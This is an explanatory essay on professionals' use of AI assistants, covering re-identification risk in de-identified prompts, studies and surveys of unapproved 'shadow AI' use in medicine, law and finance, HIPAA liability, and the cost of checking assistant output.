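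Even people trying to remove identifiers miss some. *Towards Automatic Generation of Shareable Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Neural Language Models* (2019) cites a 2008 experiment in which 14 clinicians searched 130 clinical notes by hand. The most successful found 94% of the identifiers and the least successful found 63%. A doctor at the end of a shift would probably do worse with a full hospital note, though she might do better with a three-line prompt written from scratch.

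### Counting the people who match

K-anonymity is a common measure of the protection that remains. A set of records is k-anonymous if every combination of indirect identifiers in it matches at least k records. For a prompt, k is the number of people in a given population, including the patient, who fit the description. If k is 1, only the patient fits it. Privacy researchers often treat a k below 5 as too low, and the US agency that runs Medicare prohibits publishing counts between 1 and 10 from its data. HHS sets no universal value for k.

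An invented example shows how quickly k falls. Suppose the physician's hospital serves 400,000 people, half of them male. If their ages are spread evenly from 0 to 79, about 2,500 of the 200,000 men and boys are 47. Mr Reyes has a condition found in 1 person in 1,000, so on average two or three of those 2,500 have it. If 1 man in 100 drives a bus, Mr Reyes is almost certainly the only bus driver among them.

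| Detail added to the prompt | People who match if she gives his exact age | People who match if she gives only the decade |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| Male | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Age | 2,500 | 25,000 |
| Condition found in 1 in 1,000 | 2 or 3 | 25 |
| Bus driver | Probably 1 | Probably 1 |

This calculation assumes the traits are independent, meaning the condition is as common among 47-year-old men and among bus drivers as in everyone else. But traits are often linked. If the condition mostly affects the elderly, Mr Reyes may be the only 47-year-old man who has it, and could then be identified without his job. If years of sitting at the wheel help cause it, several other bus drivers may have it too. The true k could therefore be higher or lower than the figure in the table.

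Even so, the table is a fair guide to which disguises are worth using. A pseudonym doesn't change how many people fit the description. Giving a decade instead of an exact age makes ten times as many people fit, and leaving out the job has an even larger effect. Calling him a postman would mislead someone trying to identify him, but it could by chance describe a real postman with the same condition.

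Even with a k of 1, HHS points out, the person doing the matching also needs a source that contains names, such as a voter register, and a way to link it to the record. Few outsiders have a list of everyone in the district with Mr Reyes's condition, but his colleagues at the bus depot don't need one to recognise him, because they already know his age, his job and perhaps why he was off work.

### Anonymity over a whole conversation

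Doctors rarely give an AI assistant all the details at once. They ask a question, get a general answer, add the patient's medication, and ask again. Each message may look harmless, but the AI provider holds the whole conversation.

Weatherhead, Hasan and colleagues simulated this process in *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations* (2026). They used computer-generated records of 133,262 fictional patients, drew 5,000 at random and revealed up to 11 details about each, roughly in the order doctors present a case. They started with decade of age, sex, race, ethnicity and marital status. They then added the main diagnosis, the secondary diagnosis, the main drug, whether the patient had had a procedure, whether the patient had an allergy, and the year of the first recorded visit. None of these details is on the Safe Harbor list. After revealing each one, the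 researchers counted how many of all the records still matched. They used fictional patients partly because publishing such statistics about real ones could itself help an attacker.

Once all the details were revealed, 79.9% of the patients had a k below 5, and 64.6% were unique. The median patient fell below 5 at the seventh detail, or at the fourth when the rarest details were revealed first. The order affected how quickly anonymity disappeared but not the final result, because the same set of details matches the same patients in any order.

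These figures probably overstate the risk of a short, ordinary prompt. Ethnicity and the main diagnosis caused the largest single falls in k, and the simulated records describe ancestry in unusually fine detail. A physician asking about chest pain may not mention ancestry or marital status, and would rarely give the year of the patient's first visit. The risk would also be lower in a larger population. In a district of 400,000, three times the simulated population, the same description would fit about three times as many people, so a patient with a k of 4 in the simulation might have a k of 12.

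Other simplifications have the opposite effect and make the risk look lower. The simulation revealed only one main diagnosis and one main drug, and it left out laboratory values and doctors' free-text notes. A doctor who pastes in a whole note discloses far more than 11 details at once. Weatherhead and colleagues say that they cannot tell whether the simulation overstates or understates the risk overall without testing real records. They also stress that a low k does not mean a patient has been identified, and they know of no published case in which anyone has identified a patient from a clinical conversation with a chatbot. The study shows convincingly that checking each message separately is not enough, but it doesn't measure how likely a patient is to come to harm.

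It is also unclear whether such a conversation breaks the law. Each message complies with Safe Harbor on its own, but together they might fail the actual knowledge test, because the doctor knows who the patient is and can see the description narrowing. Weatherhead and colleagues found no enforcement action or official guidance on this. HHS's definition of actual knowledge protects the doctor more than the patient, because a regulator would probably struggle to prove a violation unless the patient was obviously recognisable.

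### Attempts to identify people

In *DIRI* (Morris, Campion and colleagues, 2024), researchers trained a model to match redacted notes on heart-failure patients at a New York medical centre to a table of the patients' details. The model picked the right patient about 90% of the time when nothing was masked, and still did so for 9% of the notes after the best of three de-identification tools had masked everything it recognised as identifying.

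Both figures come from a test that favored the model. When the researchers used the first note on file for each patient, the model identified only 5%, so they switched to notes with more identifying details and let the model read more of each one. They had also trained it on notes and patient details from the same hospital, which an outsider would not have. An attacker using the same sort of model at the time therefore probably could not have done much better than 9%. The fall from 90% to 9% is good evidence that thorough masking helps a great deal.

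Language models have since made searching much cheaper. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent with web access profiles of 33 scientists who had discussed their past research in interviews. Anthropic had published the interviews after removing some details to protect the scientists. The agent named 11, and 9 of the names appeared to be right when the researchers checked by hand. It refused or gave up on the other 22. Each attempt cost one to four dollars.

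Scientists are easy to identify because their papers are online and describe the same projects. Mr Reyes's condition is not on the web, so the agent would have had little to match it against. But a defendant whose arrest made the news could be identified in much the same way as the scientists, and so could a listed company that publishes quarterly accounts. Lermen and colleagues note that a skilled investigator could have followed the same clues. But somebody who would never have paid for an investigator can now try hundreds of names.

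Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, argue that careless redaction is only part of the problem. Regulators wrote Safe Harbor with tables in mind, where each column is either an identifier or not. In a clinical note, ordinary details correlate with the patient's identity, and those same correlations make the note useful to a doctor. SAN's *HIPAA promised to keep your medical data secret* describes one of their examples, a de-identified note that mentioned only a pregnant woman who enjoyed horse riding. According to SAN, an AI model singled out the patient, correctly inferring her sex, her social class and the sort of neighbourhood she lived in. The note already gave her sex. The other two inferences would narrow a search, but many riders live in prosperous neighbourhoods, so they fall well short of revealing her name.

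### What a disguise costs

Jiang and colleagues' argument also explains why a good disguise tends to produce a worse answer. If Mr Reyes has a bad back, his job is probably part of the cause, and an assistant that hasn't been told he drives a bus can't suggest adjusting his seat. If the physician has changed his job to postman, the assistant may wrongly attribute the pain to carrying a mailbag. Invented facts are riskier than missing ones because the assistant can ask for missing details but has no reason to question a false statement.

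Statisticians deliberately alter data, for example by moving each patient's age up or down by a year or two. HHS lists this among the accepted methods, but it is meant to keep averages and similar properties of a whole dataset roughly intact, which doesn't help when a prompt describes one patient. If the altered age crosses the threshold at which a drug becomes unsafe, the answer is wrong for that patient.

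Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues measured how much clinical information is lost when software de-identifies notes (*Not What the Doctor Ordered*, 2025). They ran several tools on 204 Canadian referral letters to rheumatologists and 2,000 American hospital discharge summaries, after replacing the real identifiers with fake ones. For three tools on each set, they took 500 items that each tool had wrongly removed, and a computer scientist and a physician judged whether losing each item changed the clinical meaning. Depending on the tool, between 14 and 89 of the 500 removals changed the meaning in the letters, and between 252 and 444 did in the discharge summaries. Physicians rated most of these losses as serious.

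The sample contained only the software's mistakes, so these counts don't mean that half of a de-identified discharge summary is misleading. By a separate automated measure, the tools preserved the clinical meaning of roughly 95% of the text in the referral letters. Software may delete a drug's name because it looks like a surname, but a doctor editing her own prompt is unlikely to do so. She has difficulty with details that are both identifying and relevant. Aghakasiri and colleagues point out that a patient's employment can affect treatment, and in the table Mr Reyes's job brought k down to 1.

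Pseudonyms keep a text more useful than blanks do. *Robust Privacy Amidst Innovation with Large Language Models Through a Critical Assessment* (2024) reports that language models wrote more useful synthetic clinical notes when the source text contained dummy identifiers than when it contained blanks. Writing synthetic notes is a different task from answering a doctor's question, but the result makes sense because a consistent false name still lets a reader follow who did what. A lawyer summarising a dispute between three brothers will get a clearer answer with three invented names than with three blanks. She then has to put the real names back in the right places, and a mistake there could do more harm than a clumsy summary.

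Few professionals say directly that disguising or withholding details led to poor answers. Hu and colleagues warn that an assistant may misunderstand a heavily distorted prompt and give a less relevant reply, but they quote no participant who says this happened. One of their participants, a software developer, did complain that if he had to keep filtering out unusable information, the tool would add to his burden and lose its point. The clearest statement comes from a public defender, who told Cheong and colleagues that a tool needs as much information as possible to be effective and that "confidentiality is what limits me from doing that."

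For some work, disguising confidential details is impractical. Almost all the defenders (16 of 17) were eager to use AI to make sense of the evidence that prosecutors hand over. One described receiving 12 hours of video, of which perhaps 10 had nothing to do with the crime, and another had a case with more than 100,000 records. Someone would have to go through all 12 hours of video to give everyone in it a pseudonym, which is the work the assistant was supposed to save. Disguise is also impractical when an AI scribe records a consultation, because the clinician can't control what the patient says.

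### When a disguise helps, and when a contract is better

Disguising a prompt still gives some protection. If the patient's name is removed, an employee of the AI provider who reads the chat doesn't learn who he is, nobody can find the chat by searching for his name, and the name stays out of any training data. Making the remaining details less specific protects him more. HHS cites estimates that date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code together are unique for more than half of US residents, while year of birth, sex and the first three digits of the ZIP code are unique for about 0.04%.

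A suitable contract can remove much of the need to disguise or withhold details, because it permits the disclosure and limits what the provider may do with the data. Weatherhead and colleagues recommend either a cloud service covered by a business associate agreement or an open model that runs on the hospital's own computers. With either option, fewer people can see the conversation, and they have a duty to protect it. But anyone who can read the logs can still work out who the patient is, so the hospital has to control access to them.

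**Clinicians.** If a business associate agreement is in place and the hospital has approved the assistant's use, the physician should usually give it the true clinical facts and leave out whatever the task doesn't need. Changing Mr Reyes's age or job would then add a clinical risk to reduce a privacy risk that the contract already covers. It could also make it harder for the hospital to work out later which patient's care a chat had affected.

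Without an agreement, it is safest to leave the patient out of the prompt. If the physician asks for plain-language instructions for an adult going home with a wrist in plaster, she discloses nothing about Mr Reyes and loses very little, because she can add his details herself afterwards. This works well for common conditions and routine documents, but badly for a puzzling case, where the odd combination of findings is both what she needs to ask about and what makes the patient recognisable. Weatherhead and colleagues give the example of maple syrup urine disease, an inherited disorder so rare that the diagnosis alone can bring k down to 1. Removing the name won't protect a patient like that, so the physician needs to use a tool covered by an agreement or ask a colleague. Even if she disguises the patient perfectly, she is using an unapproved tool if the hospital has not cleared it. In Europe,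 GDPR also treats data under a pseudonym as personal data for a hospital that can match the pseudonym to the patient.

**Lawyers.** The American Bar Association's official comment on its confidentiality rule allows a lawyer to discuss a matter as a hypothetical if there is no reasonable likelihood that the listener could identify the client or the situation. This is also a sensible test for prompts. A question about how long a tenant in Ohio has to sue over a withheld deposit easily passes, but the island pharmacy example fails, as would most cases that have been in the news.

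Lawyers also have to be careful about which facts they change. Moving an accident from March to June may make an expired claim appear to be in time, and moving it to another state may change which law applies. It is usually better to leave a fact out and ask the assistant to state its assumptions. When the task depends on the confidential details, as in reviewing evidence or planning a defence, the lawyer needs a tool whose contract protects the material, along with the client's informed consent if the tool learns from its inputs.

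Some restrictions apply even when identifying details are disguised or removed. Two of the defenders described protective orders that would prohibit uploading a warrant even with the informant's name removed. California's Senate Bill 574 reportedly covers nonpublic information as well as identifying details. If so, replacing a client's name may not be enough for a California lawyer whose prompt still includes an unpublished settlement figure.

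For analysts with inside information, the secret is the deal, so k should count the companies that fit the description. Imagine a market of 4,000 listed companies. The analyst removes the target's name but mentions its industry, which leaves 200 companies, its approximate size, which leaves 20, and its chief executive's recent departure, which leaves 5. A k of 5 would meet the usual convention for a patient, but it gives a takeover very little protection because a dishonest reader can invest equally in all five companies. If the target rises by 40% and the others stay where they are, he makes 8%. The trader who asked Hu and colleagues about the mosaic theory was thinking of how analysts legitimately combine small details, but a reader can also combine the details in an analyst's prompt.

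Some financial tasks are unusually easy to do with disguised figures. An analyst who wants help with a valuation formula can multiply every figure by the same undisclosed number, which leaves the margins and growth rates unchanged. But those ratios may match the published accounts of only one company, which would identify it. It is safer for her to ask how to build the formula and then enter the real figures in her own spreadsheet.

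Disguising anything closer to the deal is a poor substitute for using an enterprise account that the firm has approved for inside information. The account's contract must bar the provider's staff and other customers from seeing the prompts, and the firm must make sure that its own traders can't read them either. Even then, the client's confidentiality agreement may rule out the tool. If it does, or if the firm has no such account, the analyst should keep the deal out of the assistant until it is public, which is a short wait compared with how long Mr Reyes's diagnosis must stay private.

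## Using AI tools the employer has not approved

Shadow AI is the use of AI tools for work without the employer's approval. The name comes from "shadow IT", an older term for the personal cloud drives and messaging apps that staff use when the official software doesn't suit them. Employers approve tools for specific tasks, so using a chatbot for diagnosis is shadow AI if the employer approved it only for drafting letters.

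The term covers acts that differ widely in seriousness. Suppose the emergency physician's hospital has banned public chatbots and she uses one to shorten an email about the staff rota. She has broken a policy and the hospital could discipline her, but the email affects no patient. If the hospital has never issued a rule about AI, she has broken no policy, unless an older one requires approval for outside software. But if she pastes in Mr Reyes's history and no business associate agreement covers the chatbot, the disclosure is unlawful even if her head of department told her to go ahead.

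Surveys tend to merge different kinds of unauthorised AI use. A respondent who admits to it may have defied a ban, worked for an employer with no policy, or broken the law. A percentage that combines all three doesn't measure how often staff put patients or clients at risk.

### Physicians in Sweden and Arizona

Petersson and colleagues published their study of Swedish physicians in July 2026, but the survey answers date from December 2023 to January 2024, about a year after ChatGPT appeared. A polling company invited 557 physicians from an online panel and received 357 complete responses, paying each respondent about $148. Only physicians who already used AI in their work could take part, so the survey can't show how common AI use was, approved or unapproved.

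The survey's open questions covered how AI had changed the physicians' work, which functions would help them, what had influenced their decision to use it or not, and what challenges they saw. The survey was not designed to study shadow AI, but while coding the answers, the researchers noticed that physicians were describing tools, mainly ChatGPT, that no hospital had bought and nobody had certified for medical use. They had not expected this and started the coding again.

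The researchers therefore applied the label "unauthorised" themselves, based on the kind of tool and on respondents' use of personal accounts and private devices. That is a reasonable inference for Sweden in late 2023, but the respondents were anonymous, so the researchers could not check it against any employer's policy.

The answers fell into four groups by purpose. One purpose was clinical work, where physicians asked ChatGPT for a second opinion as they would a colleague. One physician entered a de-identified history, examination findings and test results, and got back a list of possible diagnoses. Others asked about rare conditions or puzzling symptoms, and one wrote in English because ChatGPT worked better in English than in Swedish.

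In administrative work, physicians reported using AI to explain things to patients. One gave it information from complex radiology reports and had it write letters that patients could follow. Physicians also used AI for research and professional development, mostly to keep up with the literature. Several were curious about what AI could do and had programmed their own tools to find out. One of them used these tools to get information quickly before making decisions.

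Petersson and colleagues did not count how many physicians gave each answer, so nobody knows which purpose was most common. The answers rarely described what physicians typed into the tools or how they checked the output. Some respondents worried, among other things, that younger colleagues would rely on AI and never build up clinical experience.

The researchers distinguish between breaking the law and breaking an employer's rules. They regard clinical use as the clearest legal violation, because of the medical-device rule, and place administrative and exploratory use in "gray zones" that are mainly a matter for the employer. This classification does not account for the data in the prompt. The physician who asked for possible diagnoses had de-identified the data, while the one who turned radiology reports into letters did not mention doing so. If those reports identified patients, writing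 the letters may have been the more serious breach, under GDPR, even though it counts as administrative use.

In *Assessment of Non-Institutional AI Tool Usage Among Clinicians*, Pungitore and Mosier (2026) surveyed staff and students at a medical college and its partner hospital in Tucson, Arizona, between 20 May and 26 June 2026. Of 44 respondents, 43 had used AI for at least one work task in the previous six months. The institutions provided only one AI tool, an Oracle product for clinical documentation. All 43 still counted as users when the researchers excluded documentation tools, note-drafting and transcription.

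Chatbots such as ChatGPT and decision-support tools such as OpenEvidence were the most popular, with 28 users each. More than 60% of respondents used AI to write emails or draft letters and reports. Those who spent the most time on clinical work also often used it to help with diagnosis and clinical decisions.

The figure of 43 out of 44 is not a reliable estimate of how common these tools were among the roughly 2,000 people eligible for the survey. The researchers could email them only once, and about 2.2% completed the survey. People who like AI were probably more willing to answer. The survey establishes only that at least 43 of the roughly 2,000 used these tools. The true number is surely much higher, but it can't be estimated from these responses.

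Pungitore and Mosier also studied "non-institutional" tools, meaning any that the institution does not provide, manage or govern, whether or not it forbids them. Their examples included the grammar checker Grammarly and Google's AI search, so a resident who read an AI-generated answer above her search results could count as a user. Pungitore and Mosier did not ask what data people entered, so it is unclear how many patients' details, if any, the 43 users disclosed.

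### Law firms, tax departments and banks

The most useful figures for law and finance come from Thomson Reuters' *Future of Professionals Report 2026* (2026), which draws on a survey of 1,816 professionals in 62 countries, conducted in March and April 2026. It found that 34% used AI tools their organisation had not approved. Thomson Reuters has an interest in the findings because it sells an AI assistant, CoCounsel, to lawyers and accountants, and the chief executive's foreword promotes CoCounsel as meeting the standard that such work requires.

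The share hardly varies between groups. It was 36% among the 404 in-house professionals in Thomson Reuters' *Actionable insights for corporate leaders* (2026), of whom 203 worked in legal departments, 151 in tax, accounting or trade, and 50 in risk and compliance. It was 34% among more than 736 people in law firms in *Actionable insights for law firm leaders* (2026) and 35% in *Actionable insights for tax and audit firm leaders*, both also from Thomson Reuters. With 404 respondents, chance alone could move a result by about five points either way, even in a random sample, so these differences are too small to show that one profession is more careful than another.

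The count is probably a fair rough guide, since the company gains little from reporting 36% rather than 30%. The wording is a bigger limitation, because "not sanctioned" covers both tools the employer has banned and tools it has never considered. The term may mean almost nothing in a very small firm, and the tax and audit results include firms of one to three people, where the respondent may also be the one who approves tools.

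Unapproved tools are a particular problem for auditors because their work depends on a record of how they reached their conclusions. Thomson Reuters points out that if someone uses such a tool on a client's accounts, the firm has no log of what went in, what came out or whether anyone checked it. If a regulator or a client's lawyer asked about that work years later, the firm could not say what part AI had played, even if the tool was secure and the answer correct.

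Individual cases show that bank staff use unapproved tools, but good survey figures on how often they do so are harder to find. In May 2026, an employee of CB Financial Services, the parent company of Community Bank in Pennsylvania, uploaded a file containing customers' names. Tearsheet's *Why banks can’t policy their way out of shadow AI* cites the incident as an example of the harm that unapproved tools can do.

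Cyberhaven, a data-security company, analysed logs of data movements at 222 companies for the financial-services edition of its *2026 AI Risk Report* (2026). It reports that employees put financial data, source code and intellectual property into a range of AI tools, many of them outside the IT department's view and some under personal accounts. Logs are better evidence of this than what employees remember or admit. But the companies were presumably Cyberhaven's customers, which already had reason to worry about leaks, and logs can't show whether a manager had agreed to the use.

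The available figures for financial advisers measure overall AI use and do not separate approved tools from others. Structured Retail Products' *AI adoption rises among advisers* reports a spring 2026 survey by the firm InspereX, in which about 70% of 783 advisers used at least one AI tool. Jones's (2026) *AI use doubles among advisers but reluctance around client-facing adoption remains* reports that the share of British advice firms using AI rose from 29% to 60% in a year. These figures suggest that many advisers started using AI recently, so their firms have had little time to write rules for it.

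### Breaking policy and keeping quiet about it

The largest survey of policy breaches covers employees of all kinds. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, including more than 32,000 workers, for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. The survey ran from November 2024 to January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). KPMG, which sells advice on AI, helped pay for the research, but the university team ran it independently.

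In an anonymous survey, almost half of employees who used AI at work said they had used it in ways that broke their employer's policies. About half said they had uploaded copyrighted material or company information, such as financial or customer data, to public AI tools. Both figures include people who said they did so only "rarely". The researchers suspect that respondents understated their lapses despite the anonymity.

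Gillespie and colleagues also asked employees whether their employer had a policy on generative AI. Such behaviour was most common among employees whose employer had banned generative AI (67%), followed by those whose employer had a policy guiding its use (56%). It was less common among those who did not know whether a policy existed (38%) and those whose employer had none (33%).

The 33% figure mixes the categories. The researchers count an employee who uploads a customer list as contravening policy, even if her employer has no AI policy. She may well have broken a confidentiality rule or a data-protection law, but if the file contained nothing sensitive, she may not have broken any rule.

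The 67% also does not prove that bans encourage the behaviour they forbid. The question went to people who used AI at work, and employees who obey a ban on generative AI might use no AI at all. Those employees are then not counted, so rule-breakers are over-represented. Employers may also introduce bans because staff have already been uploading things they should not.

In the same survey, 57% of employees who used AI at work had presented its output as their own or avoided revealing that they had used it. Some may have kept quiet about a legitimate tool because they wanted credit for the writing or feared that colleagues would think less of them, so the figure doesn't measure how many were hiding a breach. Still, an employer has little reason to assume that nobody is using AI just because nobody mentions it.

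Fifty-six percent of employees had used AI tools at work without knowing whether this was allowed. Only two in five employees said their employer had a policy or guidance on generative AI, and almost one in five did not know whether it had one.

The survey did not look at doctors, lawyers or bankers separately, but it did compare industries. AI use was among the highest in finance and insurance and among the lowest in health care. The survey found no difference between industries in careless or inappropriate use after accounting for how often people used AI. If the same is true of professionals within each industry, which the survey can't confirm, working in a regulated field does little by itself to prevent such use.

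### Liability under HIPAA

Schoolcraft and colleagues explain that an American hospital may face fines, a corrective action plan and closer oversight by regulators if one of its physicians discloses patient information to an unapproved chatbot. They describe HIPAA as a strict liability framework, under which good intentions do not make the disclosure lawful.

The hospital must also sanction the physician in some way. Criminal liability is possible, but prosecutors generally reserve it for wilful misconduct, fraud or the misuse of patient data for personal gain, so they are unlikely to charge a physician who wanted clearer discharge instructions. The risk can be greater under state law if the patient's history mentions reproductive health, mental health or drug use, because some states protect that information more strictly.

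Signing her own agreement with the AI provider might not solve the problem. Schoolcraft and colleagues consider the legal status of such individual agreements unsettled, and she would usually still need the hospital's approval.

If a clinician realises after using an AI tool that she has disclosed confidential data, she should tell the hospital's privacy or compliance officer when it happened, what kind of data she sent, which tool she used and how she sent it. The hospital needs these details for its risk assessment. It could probably recover some of them from its own records if she had used an approved tool, but if she used a personal account, it relies on her to report them.

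Schoolcraft and colleagues want hospitals to make staff feel safe about reporting. This is in tension with the duty to impose sanctions, although retraining counts as a sanction and a sensible hospital would go no further after an honest mistake. Dismissal is also a possible sanction, and a physician deciding whether to report herself may be thinking of that.

HIPAA does not cover an email about the staff rota or a general question about drug doses, so we cannot assume that every user in the Arizona survey violated it.

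### Misconduct or unmet need

Some people who study shadow AI see it as misconduct that exposes patients and clients to risks they never accepted, while others see it as a sign that employers have failed to provide tools that staff need.

The argument that this is misconduct starts with the physician gaining while the patient bears the risk. The physician saves twenty minutes, and Mr Reyes's history goes to a company he has never dealt with. Petersson and colleagues describe a similar imbalance between physicians, who see the benefits at once, and their employers, who take on legal and security risks that build up over time. They inferred this from theory and earlier literature, and their survey did not measure it, but it is hard to dispute. Professional duties exist largely because people with access to others' secrets can find it convenient to be careless with them.

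Gillespie and colleagues found that high earners and employees with AI training were more likely than others to report inappropriate or complacent use, even after allowing for how often they used AI. High earners were also more likely to break AI policies. This is some evidence that ignorance and lack of status are not the whole explanation. The researchers suggest that such people may feel their seniority or knowledge entitles them to decide for themselves, but the survey did not cover motives. That attitude would be a familiar failing in a surgeon or a law partner.

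Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* reports a similar pattern from a survey of more than 1,000 American employees by Cybernews, a security news site. Unapproved AI tools were used by 59% of employees overall and 93% of executives and senior managers. Executives and senior managers are best placed to get a tool approved, so lack of access is probably not the only reason people use unapproved ones. Their behavior also gives their staff some excuse for not taking the approval process seriously.

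The argument that staff use unapproved tools because of an unmet need is strongest where the employer provides almost no AI tools. In Tucson, the only official AI tool was for clinical documentation, so a clinician who wanted help with a literature search had no official tool for it. The Swedish physicians said they wanted help with rare diagnoses, explanations for patients and complicated medication choices. Wolters Kluwer's *Shadow AI* (2026) also reports that health-care providers use unapproved tools to work faster, although Wolters Kluwer sells software to hospitals and would benefit from selling them more.

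Tearsheet makes a related argument that banks buy AI tools before working out which tasks the tools are meant to support, and that employees then notice the official tool can't keep up. A commentator named Ubaghs, quoted in American Banker's *Rise of 'shadow AI' presents dilemmas for tech leaders*, says that secret use is "not necessarily bad" because it may show employers where AI improves people's work. That is true of an analyst who secretly uses AI to speed up a spreadsheet formula, but it is hard to justify to a customer whose name was in an uploaded file.

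Thomson Reuters blames the use of unapproved AI tools on employers that are slow to adopt AI. In *Corporate Inaction on AI Casts a Long Shadow* (Zimick, 2026), the head of its corporate business writes that for many professionals shadow AI is "a survival instinct", and argues for specialised professional tools, which the company sells. The survey found that 58% of corporate professionals feel pressure from colleagues and other stakeholders to adopt AI faster, but this figure does not show that the pressure leads them to use unapproved tools. The company's main report says that people may also use such tools out of convenience or curiosity.

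Thomson Reuters's figures on access are also inconclusive. It reports that 59% of corporate professionals lack tools that meet professional standards of accountability, but it sets that standard itself, so someone with a secure general-purpose chatbot from her employer might still count as lacking one. Insightful Accountant's *Thomson Reuters study finds Governance needs to catch up to AI-adoption* reports that 60.8% of respondents in tax and audit firms had and used professional-grade tools, while 35.4% used unauthorised ones at least occasionally.

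The two shares don't show whether people with good official tools still use unauthorised ones. Because the shares add up to less than 100%, the two groups might not overlap at all. Every user of unauthorised tools would then lack a good official one, as the unmet-need view predicts. But the overlap could also be large. Only a breakdown of unauthorised use by access to good official tools would show which is the case.

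Petersson and colleagues try to combine the two views. They use the idea of "unethical pro-organizational behavior", which means breaking rules to help one's organisation, to describe physicians who break data policies to serve patients better. They conclude that hospitals should treat shadow AI as a source of innovation as well as a violation. They also doubt that prohibition alone would end it, although their survey did not test that.

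The study's evidence for the underlying need is weaker than its conclusion suggests. The physicians said which functions they wanted, but none of them said, when discussing administrative work, that they wanted a formally approved tool. Few hospitals had an approved chatbot in late 2023, so physicians had little chance to find one inadequate. The study shows that physicians found ChatGPT useful when they had few alternatives, but it doesn't show that official tools had failed them.

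*Shadow AI and the Limits of Institutional Agility* (Rader and Brownstein, 2026), a commentary on the Swedish study, places shadow AI in a long medical tradition. Doctors prescribe drugs for uses that the label doesn't cover. Before hospitals had a secure way to share pictures of wounds, doctors also took them on their own phones and sent them through messaging apps.

The comparison with prescribing works reasonably well for clinical reasoning, since in both cases a doctor relies on her own judgement without formal approval. It doesn't work for disclosure, because an unusual prescription doesn't send patient records to an outside company. The wound photographs are a closer match but not a reassuring one, because the doctors had a real need and their patients' pictures still ended up in messaging apps.

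Rader and Brownstein are less tolerant of unapproved use than this history might suggest. They argue that a clinician thinks about the individual patient, while a health system has to keep a whole population's trust for decades, and that one well-publicised failure can discredit a technology for years. They describe the motives in the Swedish study by Petersson and colleagues as largely individual, quoting "rapid productivity gains" and the chance to "experiment with cutting-edge technology". However, both phrases come from entries in the study's table that summarise earlier literature. The physicians' own answers included curiosity, but also finding rare diagnoses and writing letters that patients could understand.

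They mainly propose that hospitals need both speed and trust. Clinicians will keep using their workarounds if a hospital is open with staff and patients but slow to approve tools, while a hospital that moves fast without earning trust risks a backlash. Their example is the Federated Data Platform, which NHS England bought from the American company Palantir. NHS England credits the platform with about 110,000 additional patients treated in operating theatres, but roughly 60,000 patients withdrew their records over about four months in mid-2026. In July, a parliamentary committee recommended that the government prepare to drop the platform.

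The platform was an official purchase, so the episode can't explain why clinicians use unapproved chatbots. But it is evidence against a simple version of the unmet-need view, that the problem disappears once the hospital buys a tool that works. Patients may also object to an approved tool, and they have had very little say in the debate about shadow AI so far.

One view is about whether the professional did wrong and the other is about why she did it, so they conflict less than they seem to. Even if the physician had no approved tool and a full waiting room, she may still have had no right to paste in Mr Reyes's history. The hospital's slowness does not make his privacy any less compromised. The hospital also can't excuse its failure to provide a usable tool by pointing out that she broke the rules. Neither view describes the many employees who never learned the rules.

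To judge how much each explanation matters, researchers would have to ask the same people whether an approved tool existed for the task, whether they knew the rule and what they put into the prompt. An employer could ask its own staff these questions, and Thomson Reuters sensibly advises companies to audit shadow AI as "a signal, not just a compliance problem". Honest answers are hard to get, though. A bank can promise leniency to an analyst who admits using a chatbot for spreadsheet formulas, but a hospital can't promise to overlook a physician's disclosure of patient information when HIPAA requires a sanction.

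## Checking the assistant's answers

Even an assistant that the employer has approved can give a wrong answer, and the professional who relies on that answer is responsible for it. Verification means checking an assistant's output against sources before relying on it.

Suppose an assistant drafts a brief for a lawyer that cites 12 cases. She could read the draft to see whether the argument makes sense and the cases sound right. She could open every case and find the passage that supports each claim. Or she could research the question herself and compare her answer with the draft. Only the last two count as verification, because reading the draft just tests it against her memory.

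Reading for plausibility works fairly well on a trainee's draft, since a trainee who has misunderstood the law often writes vaguely about it. But a language model writes fluently whether or not the content is true. An invented case comes with a realistic name, court, year and page number, so a lawyer reading the answer will notice the problem only if the case conflicts with something she already knows. She can discover that the case doesn't exist by trying to open it, or by doing the research herself and seeing that it is not among the real cases.

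Tracing also misses some errors. Williams separates errors of commission, such as a misquoted judgment, from errors of omission, such as a missing case that binds the court. All 12 citations can be correct while the most important case is missing, and nothing in the draft points to the gap. A lawyer who knows the field may still notice that a leading case is missing, so Williams slightly overstates the problem in concluding that only redoing the work can reveal an omission. But lawyers can't count on noticing one in an unfamiliar area.

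The table applies these distinctions to five mistakes. Most come from *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), a guide from Free Law Project, a nonprofit that publishes American court records.

| Mistake in the draft | Reading for plausibility | Tracing each claim | Redoing the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A case that doesn't exist | Usually misses it | Catches it | Catches it |
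| A real case that doesn't support the point | Usually misses it | Catches it if she reads the passage | Catches it |
| A real case that a later court overturned | Usually misses it | Catches it if she also looks up the case's later history | Usually catches it |
| A missing case that binds the court | Catches it only if she knows the case | Misses it | Usually catches it |
| A needless concession to the other side | Catches it if she knows her client's case well | Misses it | Usually catches it |

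### What checking costs

In the shorter paper by Hu and colleagues, participants said they treated every output as an unverified draft that needed a full check. One complained, "This isn't improving efficiency; it's just adding to my 'auditing' workload." The paper does not report how many participants worked this way. They described their checking in interviews and nobody observed it, so they may well check less than they said, for example when they are tired.

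Checking citations can use up the time an assistant saves. In an invented example, an assistant's draft saves a lawyer 40 minutes of writing, but she needs four minutes to find each case and read the relevant passage. Checking 12 citations takes her 48 minutes, so she loses 8 minutes overall. With 10 citations, she would break even. If the assistant linked each claim to the exact passage and she could check it in two minutes, all 12 would take 24 minutes and she would save 16.

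Lawyers should check their citations before filing whether or not they used an assistant, but the check goes faster for a lawyer who wrote the brief herself, because she has already read the cases during her research. Williams describes the general problem as a "verification-value paradox", in which checking often takes up most of the time that AI saves.

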